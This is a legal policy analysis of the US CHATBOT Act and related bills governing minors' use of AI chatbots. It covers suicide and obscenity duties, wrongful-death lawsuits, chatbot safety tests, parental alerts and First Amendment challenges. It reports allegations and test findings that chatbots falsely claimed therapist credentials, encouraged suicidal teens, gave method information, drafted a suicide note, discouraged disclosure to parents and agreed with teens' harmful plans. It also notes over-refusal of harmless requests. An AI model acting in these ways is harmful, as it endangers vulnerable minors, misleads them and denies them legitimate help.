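Much of what worries parents falls outside this test. A companion chatbot that plays a 14-year-old's boyfriend, declares its love every night and describes a kiss produces nothing obscene. Text alone can be obscene, but prosecutors rarely bring cases over it. It is also unclear whether a court would treat a single reply, one evening's role-play or the entire history of a three-month chat as "the work as a whole."

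Congress could use a broader term than "obscene". In 1968 the Supreme Court let New York ban the sale to minors of sexual material that adults could lawfully buy, and later laws often call such material "harmful to minors". A draft of the House's SAFE Bots Act uses a version of that phrase. The Senate's GUARD Act (2026) covers sexually explicit conduct as well as obscene material. The SAFE KIDS Act, from which the committee took these duties, also covers both, and its Senate text exempts educational and healthcare content.

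Cruz, Curtis and the committee's release all use only the word "obscene". Unless the committee text defines it differently, a court would probably apply the *Miller* test. CCDH's summary, which may be loose, says the bill lets parents restrict "sexually explicit material". That category is broader than obscenity, and the summary describes a parent's choice rather than a company's duty.

No company can ask a jury about every reply, so a cautious one would probably block all sexual role-play on minors' accounts. This would protect teens more than the bill requires, though a crude filter might also block a question about contraception. A less cautious company could go on offering romantic role-play to teens whose parents had consented. If senators want to prevent that, they need a broader term, along with the SAFE KIDS Act's exemption for health and education. (Whether the Constitution protects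 a chatbot's output as speech is a separate question.)

### Where discussing suicide ends and assisting it begins

In his markup remarks, Cruz spoke of "facilitating suicidal ideation" (thoughts of suicide). The Senate Commerce Committee's release on the vote refers instead to "materially assisting suicide" and quotes Cruz on content that "glorifies suicide". Senator John Curtis's office also uses the verb "assist", but applies it to planning a suicide as well as attempting one.

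The table applies the two main wordings to replies that a chatbot might give a teen. The entries are interpretations.

| Reply | Facilitating suicidal ideation | Materially assisting planning or an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gives suicide statistics for a health class | No | No |
| Responds kindly to a teen who sometimes wants to die, and gives a crisis line | No | No |
| Writes a poem that presents suicide as peaceful | Probably | Probably not |
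| Agrees with a lonely teen that nobody would miss him | Yes | Probably not |
| Drafts a farewell note | Yes | Probably |
| Helps a teen hide a plan from her parents | Yes | Yes |
| Gives practical instructions | Yes | Yes |

The two wordings differ mainly on encouragement. The SAFE KIDS Act would have barred companies from knowingly or recklessly offering children a chatbot that "encourages or promotes" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. If the committee kept only "materially assisting", it dropped a large part of that rule.

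A Minnesota case suggests how a court might read "assisting". William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's supreme court struck down the parts of a law that prohibited advising or encouraging suicide but kept the part on assisting. It read "assists" to cover speech that gives a person what they need to commit suicide, including instructions. A person doesn't need a farewell note to commit suicide, so a court that followed Minnesota might not count writing one as assisting, although the word "planning" in Curtis's summary suggests that it would count.

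Fiction is a harder case. A 16-year-old writing a novel can get help with a scene in which a family learns of a suicide, and the scene needs no practical detail. If she then asks for enough detail to make the method realistic, the reply would be as useful to someone at risk of suicide as a direct answer to the same question. A company can't tell the two users apart, so it makes more sense to judge the reply by the information in it than by the reason the user gives.

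Companies could avoid the problem by refusing to discuss suicide with minors at all. EFF expects services facing liability under the Kids Online Safety Act to close forums in which people help each other recover, and the CHATBOT Act would create a similar incentive. A flat refusal could also do harm. Research on suicide screening has not found that asking people about suicidal thoughts makes them more likely to have them, and a teen who gets a refusal may not try anyone else.

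### What families allege in court

According to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, the lawsuits' central allegation is that companies recognized signs of a crisis and failed to act, whether by design or omission.

The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI in federal court in Florida in 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reports her allegations that a chatbot falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist and, when Sewell shared suicidal thoughts, encouraged him to "come home" to it.

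In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app caused Sewell's death. No jury will decide that question, because Character.AI and Google later agreed to settle his family's lawsuit and others, according to Legis1. McQue reports that one of the others concerned Juliana, a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

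*Raine v. OpenAI*, the California case over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, is still open. His parents sued in August 2025, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They argue that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

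OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI wrote in its court filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also wrote that he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

The committee's wording would apply differently to the two cases. Giving a minor information about methods is material assistance on almost any reading. The best-known allegation in *Garcia*, an invitation to "come home", is encouragement, so it might fall outside a rule limited to assistance. Dissuading a boy from talking to his parents might also fall outside the rule, unless it helped him hide a plan.

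Many more families have sued since. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026), so one judge manages their shared evidence and legal questions. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among these cases, along with *Lacey*, which concerns a 17-year-old. By late July the total had reached about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman then appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, announced three more suits, including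 one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Not all of these cases involve minors. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes one, which a federal judge allowed to continue in April, about a man who killed his mother and then himself. No case against OpenAI is known to have reached a verdict. The findings in the Youth AI Privacy Act substitute, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, go further than the courts have and state as fact that teenagers have died by suicide after "encouragement or advice" from a chatbot.

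### How chatbots answer simulated teenagers

Tests can show how a chatbot behaves without anyone having to prove what caused a death. For its Fake Friend investigation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) set up ChatGPT accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds. CCDH's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* reports harmful responses in 53% of 1,200 conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote a suicide note for a hypothetical teenager.

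CCDH designed its prompts to find out whether ChatGPT would produce harmful material, so 53% is the failure rate on those prompts, not the share of teens' ordinary conversations that go wrong. CCDH also decided what counted as harmful, and it campaigns for regulation. The test dates from the summer of 2025, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since. Still, a company that wants to keep its chatbot from assisting suicide should expect some teens to ask for such help.

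In 2025, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested ten therapy and companion chatbots by posing as three troubled teenagers. As each teenager, he asked every chatbot to endorse two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%, and none opposed all six it was given. Most of the proposals were unrelated to suicide, so the result is better evidence of a tendency to agree with users than of how chatbots respond to a crisis.

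Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, wrote 30 questions about suicide, had 13 clinicians rate how risky each would be to answer, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk category. ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest, while Gemini often declined even harmless requests for statistics. The chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between, where a rule about "materially assisting" would be hardest to apply. The researchers didn't simulate minors or test long conversations.

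Long conversations may be a larger problem than short ones. Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab tested four general-purpose assistants with teen accounts in 2025. They generally handled explicit mentions of suicide well in short exchanges but did worse in longer, more realistic ones where signs of trouble appeared gradually.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI designed and graded the test itself, and the updated model still fell short in about one conversation in eleven.

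### What reasonable efforts would demand

A chatbot can answer the same question well 999 times and badly once, because the model picks its words partly at random. At that rate, if 50,000 conversations a month touched on suicide, 50 would get bad replies. Each bad reply could violate the flat ban in Curtis's summary, while compliance with a duty of reasonable efforts would depend on what the company had done to prevent such replies.

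The FTC might consider the sponsors' concerns when judging a company's efforts. The Senate Commerce Committee summary of the introduced text warns of drift in long conversations, so a company that tested only single questions would have trouble calling its efforts reasonable. The company should also run the tests on accounts it treats as minors' accounts, and repeat them whenever it changes the model. A separate program could check each reply before the user sees it. If OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted text, as the Raines allege, it would have to explain why a similar block was impractical for suicide.

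How a company responds to known failures would probably matter most. Two companies' chatbots might each give 50 harmful replies in a month. One company might find the pattern in its own tests and fix it within days, while the other ignores complaints about it for months. A flat ban would treat both companies alike, which is a good argument for a standard based on effort.

The drawback of requiring "reasonable efforts" is that no company can know in advance how much effort is enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the committee that Congress could shield minors from obscene and harmful content, but that companies' obligations should be "objective and clear". Congress could make the standard clearer by listing minimum steps, such as testing long conversations and publishing failure rates, while still allowing penalties for a company that takes those steps but ignores what it finds.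 The SAFE KIDS Act took roughly this approach by requiring a documented risk assessment before a chatbot reaches children and at least once a year afterward.

Ambrose wants targeted safeguards for documented harms but opposes content restrictions. The suicide duty is arguably both a safeguard and a restriction, though it is closer to a targeted safeguard than anything else in the bill.

### Referral to crisis services

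According to Cruz, companies would have to refer suicidal minors to "the appropriate crisis resources". In the United States, that would usually be the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which anyone can call or text. This is the easiest of the new duties to meet, and California already requires something similar of companion chatbots (California Assembly's *SB 1119*).

*Raine* suggests that a referral alone may accomplish little, because a chatbot can give a hotline number and then continue the conversation that prompted it. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, it would have met this duty many times over, even if his parents are also right that ChatGPT gave him dangerous information in the same months.

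The SAFE KIDS Act's crisis protocol would require companies to consider clinical best practices for further intervention when a child keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The Act would also require guardrails to keep the chatbot from prompting a user to get around the protocol. The sponsors' summaries of the committee text mention neither provision.

The CHAT Act 2.0, the Kim and Husted bill, would go further and prohibit AI from providing crisis counseling to minors, according to Senator Husted's office (2026). That would keep chatbots from acting as therapists, but a teen who has just written that she wants to die may take an abrupt end to the conversation as a rejection. It would be better for the chatbot to ask whether she is safe now and whether someone is nearby, and then help her contact a person. A ban on counseling would need to allow this.

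### How many alerts would be right?

A company has to decide that a minor is at risk before it can alert a parent. Suppose that 150 out of 100,000 teens are at risk in a given week, and that a detector correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

The detector flags 135 of the 150 teens at risk and misses 15. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,850 teens who aren't at risk, so only 12% of its roughly 1,130 alerts are correct. Most of the alerts are wrong, even though the detector flags only 1% of the teens who aren't at risk, because those teens far outnumber the ones who are.

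The assumed rate of 150 in 100,000 is realistic if "at risk" means having conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have such conversations. That estimate covers users of all ages, and the rate among teens could be higher or lower.

If the detector ran weekly and made its errors at random, about 41% of teens who were never at risk would trigger at least one wrong alert in a year. The true share would be lower, because the detector would tend to flag the same teens repeatedly, such as those who write dark fiction.

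Published figures for a good screening tool are no more encouraging. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, four questions that hospital staff ask young patients, caught about 97% of those at risk in its original study and wrongly flagged about 12% of the rest. Applied to the same 100,000 teens, it would raise about 12,500 alerts, and about 1% of them would be correct. Hospitals can tolerate many false alarms because a positive answer leads to a conversation with a clinician, but an automatic message would go to a parent without that step.

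A company could add human review. If trained reviewers read each flagged conversation, confirming 90% of the correct flags and rejecting 90% of the wrong ones, about 220 alerts would go out, and about 120 of them would be right. But the system would miss 28 or 29 at-risk teens instead of 15, and strangers would read more than 1,100 private conversations a week. OpenAI chose human review for its alerts to parents.

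The wording of the duty could matter more than the quality of the detector. Curtis's list requires notice if a minor "asks about committing suicide". The SAFE KIDS Act requires it if a child is at "imminent risk of suicide", or has suffered or will suffer certain other harms from using the chatbot. The CHAT Act 2.0 (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines suicidal ideation as any dialogue in which a minor expresses thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

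These triggers would produce very different numbers of alerts. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 20% of high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If all of them counted as at risk and told a chatbot, the same detector would be right about 96% of the time, but it would alert the parents of about 18,000 teens in every 100,000. Most of those teens would need support, but far fewer would need an alert urgent enough to wake their parents at night.

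### When telling a parent helps

A parent can do things a hotline can't, such as sit with a child through the night, make the home safer and take the child to a doctor the next morning. If the Raines' account is accurate, they didn't know how much danger their son was in, and the chatbot discouraged him from telling them. An alert is meant for that situation and could be worth many false alarms.

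Clinicians also involve parents when a young person's life is in danger. Guidance from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention advises clinicians to speak with the young person alone and to include the family in safety planning. Good practice is to explain at the start that confidentiality has limits, so that a later call to a parent isn't a betrayal. The SAFE KIDS Act copied this practice by requiring companies to tell children, in terms suited to their age, that a parent may receive alerts. That requirement isn't on Curtis's list of what the committee adopted.

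A detector has only what the teen has typed, which may be a quote from a song, while a clinician can ask follow-up questions before deciding whom to call.

The prospect of an alert may also keep some teens from writing about suicidal thoughts. In a 1997 experiment, Carol Ford and colleagues played 562 high school students a recording of a visit to a doctor. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 47% of the students were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. The difference is modest and may not apply to chatbots, but if it does, alerts would miss some of the teens they are meant to find.

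Alerting a parent could be dangerous for a few teens. A girl may be suicidal because her father hits her, or a boy because his parents have found out that he is gay. The SAFE KIDS Act makes an exception when there is a reasonable basis to believe that notice isn't in the child's best interest, "as determined by the Commission". The FTC can't decide individual cases quickly enough, so it would have to write general rules, for example that a company should withhold an alert if the teen has described abuse by the parent who would receive it. Even then, the company would need to contact someone else, such as a crisis service. The sponsors don't say in their accounts whether the exception survived.

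Cruz's limit of alerts to family accounts, which Liu also reports, reduces the harm to privacy, because those parents can already read the conversations and would learn from the alert only when to look. But it would leave out parents who consented only to an ordinary account. The company could often reach them in an emergency, since it has already contacted them for consent. Congress could require companies to alert these parents too, but only when danger is imminent, after a person has reviewed the conversation, and without including the transcript.

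## The First Amendment objections

The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts read it as protecting readers and listeners as well as speakers. Several groups think the CHATBOT Act would violate it. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and TikTok, says in *CHATBOTS Shouldn’t Be Legislative Vehicles for Government Censorship* that the bill copies an "unlawful identity mandate framework" that the group has fought in state after state. NetChoice is the most likely plaintiff if the bill becomes law.

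The most serious objection is to the rule that a teen needs a parent's consent. It depends on four claims:

1. Minors have a right to receive most of the speech that adults may receive.
2. The First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, or at least a person's freedom to ask it for something.
3. Requiring a parent's permission burdens that right.
4. The government can't justify the burden under the test that courts would apply.

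The objection fails if any of these is wrong. Supreme Court precedent supports the first and third quite well, but the other two are open questions.

### Minors' right to read and listen

In *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that stopped drive-in theaters from showing nudity on screens visible from the street. The city said it was protecting children, but the Court replied that minors have "a significant measure" of First Amendment protection, and that a government can't suppress speech only because lawmakers think its ideas or images are unsuitable for the young. It allowed narrow exceptions, such as material that is obscene for minors. EFF cites the case to argue that Congress may not impose one "restrictive government default" on every teenager.

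The Court also noted in *Erznoznik* that age matters in judging whether a minor can choose independently. That makes the family account rule for children under 13 much easier to defend than the consent rule as applied to a 17-year-old.

The best-known reply comes from Justice Clarence Thomas, who argued in his dissent in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that the founding generation would not have recognized any right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Thayer (2026) quotes him at length in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, one of the bill's listed supporters, three weeks before the bill appeared. No other justice joined the dissent, and the majority rejected its reasoning. Thomas might get more votes today, because only two of the five justices who joined the majority opinion were still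 on the Court by 2025.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about how social networks select posts. Barrett had questioned whether a company expresses anything when it leaves that selection to an AI.

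*Garcia*, which supporters of regulation often cite, is weak authority. It is a trial judge's preliminary ruling, which doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court will review it because the parties settled. Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' rights as well as its own, so she left open the argument that users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes.

Legal scholars disagree about that argument. Peter Salib of the University of Houston argues that AI output isn't protected speech, since the AI has no rights and the company neither writes nor intends any particular sentence. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment protects much of that output, partly because readers have an interest in information whoever or whatever produced it. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports their view. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down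 a law under which the post office held foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not those of the foreign senders.

A teen's prompts are also her own words. Thayer says a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary is. That is a fair answer to anyone who compares chatbots with social networks, but the diary comparison helps the bill's critics more than its supporters, because a law that required a 17-year-old to get permission before keeping a diary would plainly restrict her expression.

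Supporters can argue more narrowly that a chatbot app contains more than conversation. Badges and payment buttons have little to do with anyone's ideas, and Congress can regulate them more freely than answers about history. This is a good defense of some of the settings, but not of the consent rule, which keeps a teen without consent from opening an account at all.

### What *Brown* says about parents

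California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, although parents could still buy the games for them. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban 7 to 2. The state had argued that the ban helped parents, but Justice Antonin Scalia replied in a footnote that such laws "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto". He wrote that if a state could require parental consent before minors heard any speech, it could make it a crime to admit them to a political rally without a parent's written permission.

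Scalia accepted that a state may enforce a decision a parent has actually made. For example, it could require a concert promoter to turn away a teenager whose parents have told the promoter she may not attend.

The CHATBOT Act contains rules of both kinds. When a parent revokes consent and the company closes the account, the law enforces a parent's decision. When a parent never answers the company's email, the teen is refused an account because of a default set by Congress, not a parent's decision. Congress could avoid most of this problem by requiring the company to notify a parent and open the account unless the parent objects. Fewer parents would then take part, and a teen could more easily get around the rule by giving a false address.

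The bill's sponsors do not appear to have offered a constitutional defense of it. Their public argument is that it would put "parents, not Big Tech" in charge, in the words of the Senate Commerce Committee. Thayer makes a legal argument from that idea, noting that the law already requires an adult to manage a minor's brokerage account, and that parents can generally consent to a child's psychological treatment and see the records. In a related argument, Ohio defended its social media law as a rule about contracts, since anyone who opens an account agrees to terms of service.

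Buying shares isn't speech, so the brokerage comparison doesn't help much. The comparison with psychologists fits a companion app that a teen uses as a therapist, but not a general assistant that she uses to check her French. Many publishers also ask readers to accept terms of service. If accepting terms were enough to turn a restriction on reading into a rule about contracts, a state could require parental consent for a newspaper's website.

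### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

A law that burdens speech can still be constitutional. Courts consider how good the government's reasons are and how closely the law fits them, and how strictly they judge this depends on the law.

Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work about as well. California lost *Brown* under this test. It relied on studies that found a correlation between violent games and aggression, but the Court wanted proof of a direct causal link. The Court also thought the industry's voluntary ratings already did much to keep minors from buying violent games.

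Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass. The law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, though it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option. The government must also show that the harm is real and that the law would reduce it. A law that doesn't burden protected speech needs only a rational basis, and the government almost always wins under that test.

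Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its subject or message, and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws. As introduced, the CHATBOT Act's consent rule applies whatever a teen wants to discuss, which favors the government. Challengers could point to the definition of a chatbot, which excludes systems limited to customer service or education, because applying those exclusions requires looking at what a system talks about. That argument might succeed, but in a 2022 case on billboards the Supreme Court held that a rule isn't content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it.

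Supporters rely most on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites to check users' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, 6 to 3. Thayer reads the decision broadly, to mean that if a government may restrict a product in the physical world, it may use "ordinary and appropriate means" to restrict the digital version. He compares account requirements to the fence that a homeowner must put around a pool.

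But the Texas law kept minors away from material they had no right to see, and the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental to that legitimate aim. A 16-year-old has a right to read about the French Revolution, so *Paxton* doesn't settle whether Congress may require a parent's permission first. Cruz seems to have been careful about this distinction. In his markup remarks, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he cited the Texas ruling to support the SCREEN Act, which deals with pornography, but not to support his own bill.

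### Rulings on consent laws

Courts have ruled on consent rules for social media more often than on any other consent rules like the bill's. The table lists some of the main decisions since early 2025.

| Law | What it requires | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, social media | Parental consent under 18 | A district judge struck it down in March 2025 |
| Mississippi, social media | Age checks, and parental consent under 18 | The Supreme Court let the state enforce it in August 2025 while the case continued |
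| Florida, social media | No accounts under 14, parental consent at 14 and 15 | An appeals court let the state enforce it in November 2025 and applied intermediate scrutiny |
| Ohio, social media | Parental consent under 16 | An appeals court ruled for the state in June 2026 |
| Nebraska, social media | Age checks, parental consent and a monitoring dashboard for parents | A district judge blocked the first two in June 2026 but not the dashboard |
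| Texas, app stores | Parental consent before a minor downloads an app | The Supreme Court let the state enforce it in July 2026 |

States have done better in the higher courts than before trial judges. The Ohio decision is the most useful to the CHATBOT Act's supporters, because it concerns a consent rule and goes further than an order on whether a law can be enforced during a lawsuit. The court voted 2 to 1 to reverse a lower court that had stopped the law from taking effect, according to TechSpot's *Court says Ohio can require parental consent for children using social media* (2026). Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, object that the majority began with selected horror stories about social media and ignored evidence that the picture is more complicated. In 2025 they warned that *Paxton* would extend beyond pornography.

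The two Supreme Court orders are limited evidence of whether these laws are constitutional, because they decided only whether the states could enforce them for now. In the Mississippi case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that NetChoice hadn't shown enough immediate harm to justify blocking it. The Texas order, covered in Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*, still affects chatbots, because the state's law applies to minors in Texas who want to download the ChatGPT app.

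The Supreme Court may soon have a chance to decide the question. In October, NetChoice previewed a petition against the Ohio law, which it says restricts "massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). If the Court takes the case early in 2027, it might not rule until 2028. The CHATBOT Act would take effect before then if Congress passed it this month. NetChoice would have some choice about where to sue and would presumably avoid the states covered by the appeals court that ruled for Ohio.

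No court is known to have ruled on a law that requires parental consent for chatbots. Even some groups that want chatbots regulated have warned of lawsuits. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, told Maryland senators in March that it supported the aims of a state chatbot bill but that the draft carried a significant risk of litigation.

### Would the consent rule survive?

The parental permission requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. The government would have to explain why the bill's own protective settings weren't enough without a parent's permission. The evidence that chatbots harm teenagers consists largely of lawsuits, tests with simulated users, and correlations, and it is no better than the evidence the Court found inadequate in *Brown*.

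The case would be close under intermediate scrutiny. Preventing suicide and emotional dependence is clearly an important interest. The government could argue that consent takes a few minutes, and that a parent can often judge better than a company whether a particular child should use a chatbot. But the consent rule covers every use of a general assistant by anyone aged 13 to 17, which includes a lot of harmless speech. A challenger could also cite Ambrose, who favors parental controls and thinks they account for differences between families much better than sweeping age restrictions do.

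The bill has no rule for teens who chat without an account, which would help both sides in court. Challengers could argue that Congress must not consider consent vital if a teen can avoid it by not logging in. In *Brown*, the Court held a similar inconsistency against California, which had restricted violent video games but not violent cartoons. The government could answer that the gap leaves teens another way to get the same information, so the burden is small. That answer works only where services let people chat without logging in.

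The rule's chances have improved since early 2025, but a narrower rule would be more likely to survive a challenge. Ohio's law covers only children under 16. If Congress set the same age limit for its consent rule, it would avoid the hardest cases and come closer to a law that an appeals court has upheld. It could also limit the consent rule to companion chatbots, where the evidence of harm is stronger. It would have to define them by their design, because a rule that applied only to emotional or romantic conversations would look content-based.

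A court that struck down only the consent rule would normally leave the rest of the law in force. Teens could then open accounts without anyone's consent, but the bill as introduced would still require companies to lock the protective settings.

### Adults, anonymity and the CDT letter

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, wrote to the committee on 4 August, the day before the markup. *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach to children’s* (2026), published by the digital governance project CADE, quotes the letter. CDT called the CHATBOT Act "a less restrictive option than the GUARD Act" but said that it "raises constitutional concerns by incentivising age verification through a constructive knowledge standard". CDT also said the bill does too little to protect privacy and people's ability to use chatbots without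 undue burdens on their rights.

According to the letter, companies would have to close accounts that they "know" belong to minors who don't meet the bill's requirements, but a user whom a company wrongly identified as a minor would have no way to contest the decision. CDT also says that family accounts for children under 13 could require companies to keep records of "children's most private conversations", and it mentions the consent rule and the restrictive default settings for teens.

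CDT called part of the Kids Online Safety Act "likely unconstitutional", but according to CADE's account of the letter, it did not go that far about the CHATBOT Act. It supported the Youth AI Privacy Act, whose substitute has the same definition of knowledge, although it asked the committee to keep adjusting the standard in that bill.

CDT is right that the bill gives users no way to appeal a company's judgment of their age. Section 5 of the bill as introduced requires companies to give minors and their parents a way to contact them about a minor's use of the chatbot. That doesn't cover a 30-year-old whom the company has mistaken for a teen, and it doesn't require the company to reconsider. An appeal would be easy to add, and it would help the government argue that the law burdens adults no more than necessary.

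Critics also claim that the bill would end anonymous use. The Reason Foundation says adults "would be required" to hand over identifying information, but the introduced text doesn't support this. A court would have to decide whether to count against the bill any checks that companies might adopt to protect themselves. *Smith v. California* (1959) offers some precedent for doing so. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, because cautious booksellers would stop selling lawful books too. Unlike that ordinance, the CHATBOT Act requires knowledge, in a broad sense, and it expressly disclaims any duty to verify ages. A challenger would therefore need good evidence that companies were demanding ID because of the law.

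RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), an attack on the GUARD Act, asks whether someone in an abusive relationship would still seek a chatbot's advice if it meant giving up her privacy. Thayer answers that the right to anonymity protects people from retaliation and ostracism by other people, and that robots don't ostracize anyone. Thayer underrates the risk, because other people may later obtain the stored conversation.

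### Settings, advertising and obscene content

The rest of the bill doesn't depend on the consent rule, and much of it is easier to defend.

NetChoice's *Senate Commerce Committee Markup* objects to "mandated default settings that restrict functionality", but the settings differ in the constitutional questions they raise. Blocking payments regulates commerce. The label that identifies a chatbot as AI is a factual disclosure about a product, and courts usually uphold such disclosures if they are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. A ruling in Nebraska gives some support to parents' access to conversations, because the judge blocked the consent rule but left in place a dashboard for monitoring a minor's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

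Notifications and unprompted messages are a harder case because they are communications from a company's product to its users. Courts may treat similar rules differently, as they did with a California law on social media. In late 2024 a district judge blocked the law's limits on notifications to minors but not its limits on personalized feeds. In 2025 an appeals court left most of the feed limits in place but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because the rule singled out one kind of message.

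The time limit on teens without a family account is the setting hardest to defend under the First Amendment. It would cut off lawful conversation on any subject, and a parent who has consented to the teen's account can't raise the limit without also opening a family account. Scalia's remark about governmental authority applies quite directly to that parent's situation. Congress could fix this by letting any consenting parent adjust the limit without a family account. Virginia has a similar rule for social media, which limits users under 16 to one hour a day unless a parent changes the limit. NetChoice has challenged that rule in court.

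**Targeted advertising.** The First Amendment protects advertising less than other speech. To restrict ads that are lawful and not misleading, the government must show that it has a substantial interest, that the rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule is a reasonable fit for it. A ban that protects minors from marketing that exploits their private conversations should meet that test. Because of its exceptions, the bill's ban also restricts the use of data more than the ads themselves.

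Companies would probably cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. Vermont let many others use the same records but singled out marketers whose message it disliked. The CHATBOT Act's ban also singles out marketing, so the case is a real problem for the government. But the data here comes from minors' conversations with chatbots, and COPPA has restricted what companies may do with younger children's data for more than 25 years.

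**Obscene content.** Obscenity is a narrow category that the First Amendment doesn't protect, even for adults, so the committee's duty on obscene material is probably the safest rule in the bill. If Congress extended the duty to sexual material that is obscene for minors, *Paxton* and the 1968 ruling on New York's law would support it. A ban on everything sexually explicit would be riskier because it could reach sex education and serious fiction. CCIA warns that vague standards lead companies to remove lawful speech, and the SAFE KIDS Act's exemption for health and education would reduce that risk.

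The obscenity exception doesn't cover the duty on suicide. The duty depends on what a chatbot writes, so a court that treated the output as protected speech would probably apply strict scrutiny. The government would have a compelling interest in preventing suicide, and a rule confined to practical assistance would be narrow enough to have a good chance of surviving that review. A rule against "facilitating suicidal ideation", the phrase Cruz used at the markup, could cover a sad poem, so it would be harder to defend.

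## Enforcement and the effect on state laws

Under section 8 of the bill as introduced, the FTC could sue over any violation and state attorneys general could sue over some, but families could not sue under the bill. Section 9 would leave most state chatbot laws in force, so companies would have to obey those as well.

### What the FTC could do

Section 8 treats a violation of the CHATBOT Act as a violation of an FTC trade rule, so the FTC could seek civil penalties for a company's first offense without writing a rule of its own. It could also ask a court to make the company compensate users. COPPA works in much the same way. Under the FTC Act's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, a first offense usually carries no civil penalty. The FTC can order the company to stop, and a fine becomes possible if the company disobeys.

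If the company won't settle, a court decides what it owes. Before suing for penalties itself, the FTC must offer the case to the Justice Department, which has 45 days to take it.

Even if a company knows a user is a minor, it owes a penalty only if it also knew, or the circumstances fairly implied, that its conduct was prohibited. This could help companies where the bill is vague. For example, a company that offered no time limit shorter than eight hours could argue that it honestly believed this was "the most protective level of control", and a court might order it to offer a shorter one without imposing a fine. Companies could no longer rely on this argument once a court had publicly rejected that reading.

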